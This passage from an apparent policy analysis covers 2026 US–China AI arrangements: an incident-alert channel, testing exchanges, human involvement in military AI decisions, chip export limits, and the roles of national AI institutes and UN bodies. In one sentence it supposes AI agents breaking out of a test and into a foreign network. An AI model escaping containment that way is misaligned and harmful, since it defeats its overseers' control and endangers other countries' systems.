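| A channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | What counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |
| Exchanges on how to test models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Whether China has agreed to the details |
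| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to the press, 20 November | Content, timing and application |

The September texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence" (both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House text doesn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it's unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent described the channel again in his speech of 10 November but did not say whether it was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic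 stability*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor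 compliance.

Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, an interviewer asked him what minimum safeguards would involve, and he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. The report lists strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations as subjects of the written declaration that the two leaders adopted in Shenzhen with Russia's president, but it does not list AI.

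Neither government has published any commitment to verification, such as a promise to declare training runs, admit inspectors or answer accusations. If the developer in the invented case were American or Chinese, the other government could raise the matter through the channel, but it would have no right to a reply. Under Bessent's idea, each side would warn the other about serious incidents with its own models, but a government hiding a training run would not report it. The channel could be more useful after an accident. If AI agents broke out of a test and into a foreign network, a quick warning might keep the other country from mistaking the intrusion for an attack.

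Access to chips is not yet a reward for accepting checks, though Belfield suggests it should be, as do Trager and colleagues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none, KJZZ reports. Neither position offers China better access in return for inspections.

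The two governments also disagree about international bodies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. An international inspectorate with authority over American companies therefore looks unlikely under this administration. Kratsios's objection applies less to arrangements in which each country keeps its own regulator, but the United States would first need a federal regulator for the others to examine.

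### AI institutes and the United Nations

Belfield hoped that an international agency could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members then included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare their results, which shows where different methods or languages lead to different answers. An inspectorate would need such comparisons before it could hold developers in different countries to one standard.

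The network can't compel a company to hand over a model, and it doesn't certify its members. In late 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. Its members can examine a model with published weights without anyone's consent, as the British and American institutes did with GLM-5.2. They can examine a model that a company keeps to itself only if the company cooperates or a national law requires it to.

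The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises research on AI's risks and benefits each year, without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for discussion. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough to need inspection, but its mandate excludes military uses. Neither body can demand records from a developer or visit a data centre.
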